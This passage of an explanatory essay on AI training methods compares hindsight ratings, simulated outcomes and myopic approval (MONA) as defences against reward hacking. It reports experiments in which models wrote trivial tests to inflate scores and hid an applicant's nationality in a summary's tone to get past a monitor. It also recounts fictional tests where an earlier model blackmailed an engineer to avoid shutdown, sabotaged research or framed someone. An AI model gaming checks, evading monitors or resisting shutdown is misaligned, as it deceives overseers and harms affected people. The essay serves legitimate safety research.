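A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the advisers, and might have chosen the one that left people worse off. This is good evidence that the problem affects real people as well as simulated ones, although the participants received prepared replies and weren't actually buying televisions.

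The training also had some effect outside the shop. On a set of tests for made-up information, where higher scores are better, the original model averaged 0.44. Training on shopping conversations with hindsight ratings raised the average to 0.50, while the same kind of training with immediate ratings resulted in 0.43.

### What a simulation can leave out

A shopper can find out within minutes whether a television has 8K resolution, but a simulation of the pipe lining would have to cover decades. After forty years, the simulated town has 50 extra patients if the simulator includes the link between the lining and the disease, and none if it doesn't. If the link is missing, the rater would probably approve the lining more confidently than before, because she would think she had seen forty years of results.

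Liang and colleagues accept that a world model can be wrong, but they argue that its errors don't depend on what the AI says, so the AI gains nothing by trying to distort them. Training can still favour options that the simulator already overrates. Suppose the true merit of a hundred linings has a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator's errors are independent of merit and have the same standard deviation. On average, the lining with the best simulated result will look about 3.5 units better than the mean but will be only about 1.8 units better.

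That is still a large improvement on choosing at random. The danger is greater when the errors depend on the harm. A simulator that omits slow diseases most overrates the linings that cause the most slow disease. If those linings are also cheap, training will steer the adviser towards them. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate for complex processes with many stages.

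### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more concerned about plans in which an early action makes a later score misleading. They call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning that at least two of the steps are needed to get the high score. Their remedy is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Let $r(s_t,a_t)$ be the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system to choose the action that maximises

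$$r(s_t,a_t)+E\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. MONA trains it to maximise

$$r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is foresight approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the system's prospects.

The ordinary objective gives a strange action credit if it leads to a high reward fifty steps later, even if nobody understands why. MONA gives an action credit only for its immediate reward and for how useful the overseer expects it to be, so the system can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer thinks each step is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA objective gives the system no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The system still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of the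 current step.

In their main experiment, a language model received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. It then had to write a program that passed those tests. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The program's score was the fraction of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers gave the test score a tenth of the weight of the program's score.

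A model would learn to write bad tests because they can increase its total reward. In an invented example, it writes ten varied, correct tests and its program passes seven. Ignoring the length penalty, its total is $0.1+0.7=0.8$. If it instead writes the same trivial test ten times, the tests are still correct and the program can easily pass them all, so the total is $0.1+1.0=1.1$. Ordinary training credits the extra 0.3 partly to the trivial tests. Under MONA, writing the tests gets a reward of 0.1 in both cases.

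The researchers trained the model ten times with each method, using the same scores. After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its only test was the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA used the standard sorting function. It scored lower on the measure used in training but did better on separate tests that the researchers had kept back.

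The researchers had told the model to program badly, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of reward hacking can happen, but does not estimate how common it is.

MONA also didn't reward varied tests in this experiment, since the score ignored variety. It only removed the advantage of trivial ones. The model's tests were somewhat narrow but mostly correct before training, and MONA gave it no incentive to make them worse. If a system starts with bad habits that the overseer can't recognise, removing the incentive for them may not correct them.

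MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. The programming model could have written a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. An adviser can falsely promise 8K resolution in a single reply, and a shopper who believes the promise would approve. RLHS addresses this problem.

### Harm hidden in a summary

Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues is closer to hidden harm. A model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only that summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in it. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow matched the recorded decision 70% of the time, while nationality matched it every time. A fair model could therefore match the recorded decision in at most about 70% of cases.

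Under ordinary training, the model exceeded that limit by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries, without mentioning it. For instance, it called a Welsh applicant's teaching job stable. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the model described the same job more doubtfully and suggested checking her employment history. Under MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

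The monitor's penalty probably didn't teach the model to hide nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began. So a system may conceal a harmful reason even if nobody penalises it for stating that reason.

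They also tested MONA in a simple grid game. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from their released data that the unwanted behaviour occurred in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and 0.0% after MONA.

In that comparison, the approval came from an exact calculation of the best way to play as the designers intended. No developer will have that for real decisions, so Heath replaced it with approval from a model that had learned from examples. The best version again avoided the unwanted behaviour completely, but it did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. In these small pilot runs, Heath trained that version for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. The system may have avoided the unwanted behaviour only because it had hardly learned to play.

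Even with good approval, an AI trained with MONA misses some useful plans. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes people could still mostly detect.

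### Should raters see simulated results?

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated results are safe to use if the AI's output can't influence the simulator. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if people rate accurately predicted results, the system regains its incentive to engineer them. With a perfect simulator, a step earns approval whenever it leads to a result that looks good, so the incentive is much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. They consider an imperfect simulator somewhat safer, because the system can't learn tricks that depend on details missing from the simulation.

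They tested a version of this with the loan applications. A copy of the model, left unchanged by training, read each summary and decided on the application. Training rewarded a summary if that decision matched the record. Although training still rewarded only one step at a time, the model again learned to convey nationality through tone.

This setup is similar to RLHS. The frozen copy corresponds to the shopper, who is supposed to read the adviser's words and act on them, and the recorded decisions correspond to the facts about the products. The model could not alter the recorded decisions, but this protection was not enough to prevent the unwanted behaviour. The loan records rewarded discrimination, whereas the shopper's hindsight rating reflected something she actually wanted, and she could recognise a bad result when she saw it.

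Hindsight therefore helps when people have false beliefs about what will happen, but not when the results they eventually see are misleading. In an invented case that combines the two problems, an AI adviser first recommends which health records the town should keep, then which lining it should buy. An accurate simulator, which the adviser can influence only through what the town does, shows a rater the town's accounts and health records after forty years. It also shows her what they would have been with the old lining.

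If the town keeps its disease register, the rater sees a saving of $2 million and 50 extra patients, and she marks the adviser down. If the town has scrapped the register on the adviser's recommendation, she sees only the saving. Training on her ratings would teach the adviser to recommend scrapping the register. If she had rated that recommendation before seeing any results, she would probably have asked what the town would gain from it, and rejected it.

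But foresight approval would not help her with the lining if nobody knew it was dangerous. She would see a lower price and no reason to object, so one-step training would favour the harmful lining, just as the first-year score did. An accurate simulation could reveal the danger if it showed her the patients themselves and not only the town's records. It could also show her what would have happened otherwise, which no real follow-up can do.

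Farquhar and colleagues have taken different positions on how much help an overseer may have. In their paper, they allow approval to come from a prediction market, in which traders bet on what will happen. They also warn that traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly bet on a high score, so that the overseer rewards the trick without knowing about it. In later comments, they ruled out rating outcomes predicted by a prediction market or any other highly accurate simulator, and said that a trusted person has to be able to understand for herself how an action would do good.

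The stricter rule fits their argument better, because traders who are paid for accuracy have no reason to care how they get a good score. However, it also limits approval of slow effects to those that people can foresee unaided, and people have only a limited record of forecasting decades ahead.

An experiment with the invented town could do much to settle the dispute. Researchers would write the simulation's rules, so they would know the true number of illnesses whatever the records showed. They would train the adviser one step at a time in every version and change only what the raters see. Some raters would see no results. Others would see results from simulators of increasing accuracy, none of which the adviser could influence directly. Within each group, some raters would see only the town's records and others would see every patient.

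If Liang and colleagues are right, making the simulator more accurate should reduce the true number of illnesses. If Farquhar and colleagues are right, it should lead more advisers to recommend scrapping the register, at least when raters see only the records. Both could happen at once, and the total number of illnesses would then show which effect was larger in this task. Each version would need several training runs, since the AI might find a trick by luck in one run and miss it in another.

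Heath suggests using the grid game to test approval based on simulated outcomes. This would take far fewer resources and could test Farquhar and colleagues' warning, but it couldn't test the benefit that Liang and colleagues found, because the game has no user for the system to mislead.

### Training with reasons

Whichever ratings developers use, they can't collect them for every kind of decision an AI system will face, so they need good behaviour in training to carry over to cases that nobody rated. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In fictional tests, an earlier model had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

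They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations. Its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used examples in which the assistant also discussed the ethics of its choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

A much smaller set of examples worked equally well. In each one, the assistant advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so the assistant itself had no incentive to misbehave. The set contained 3 million tokens, or pieces of text, compared with about 85 million in the largest set of test-like cases. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This step was important, as the rate of misbehaviour was 19% without it.

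The improvement from training on advice also carried over better. Training on cases similar to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits, so the test became less useful for finding problems and the model did not become much safer. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of those audits.

These results suggest that explaining good behaviour works better than only demonstrating it. They don't completely isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the researchers improved the answers in other ways when they added the reasons. The tests also involved immediately recognisable misconduct. A model that has learned not to blackmail anyone may still recommend a lining that makes people ill thirty years later. Developers could test this by training a model only on advice about immediate harms, then checking whether it also gives proper weight to delayed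 ones.

The results may be mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cautions that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to how it makes decisions. Developers may therefore need to study what happens inside the model, as Lindsey's team at Anthropic does, to find out whether the concern it expresses for future patients affects which lining it recommends.
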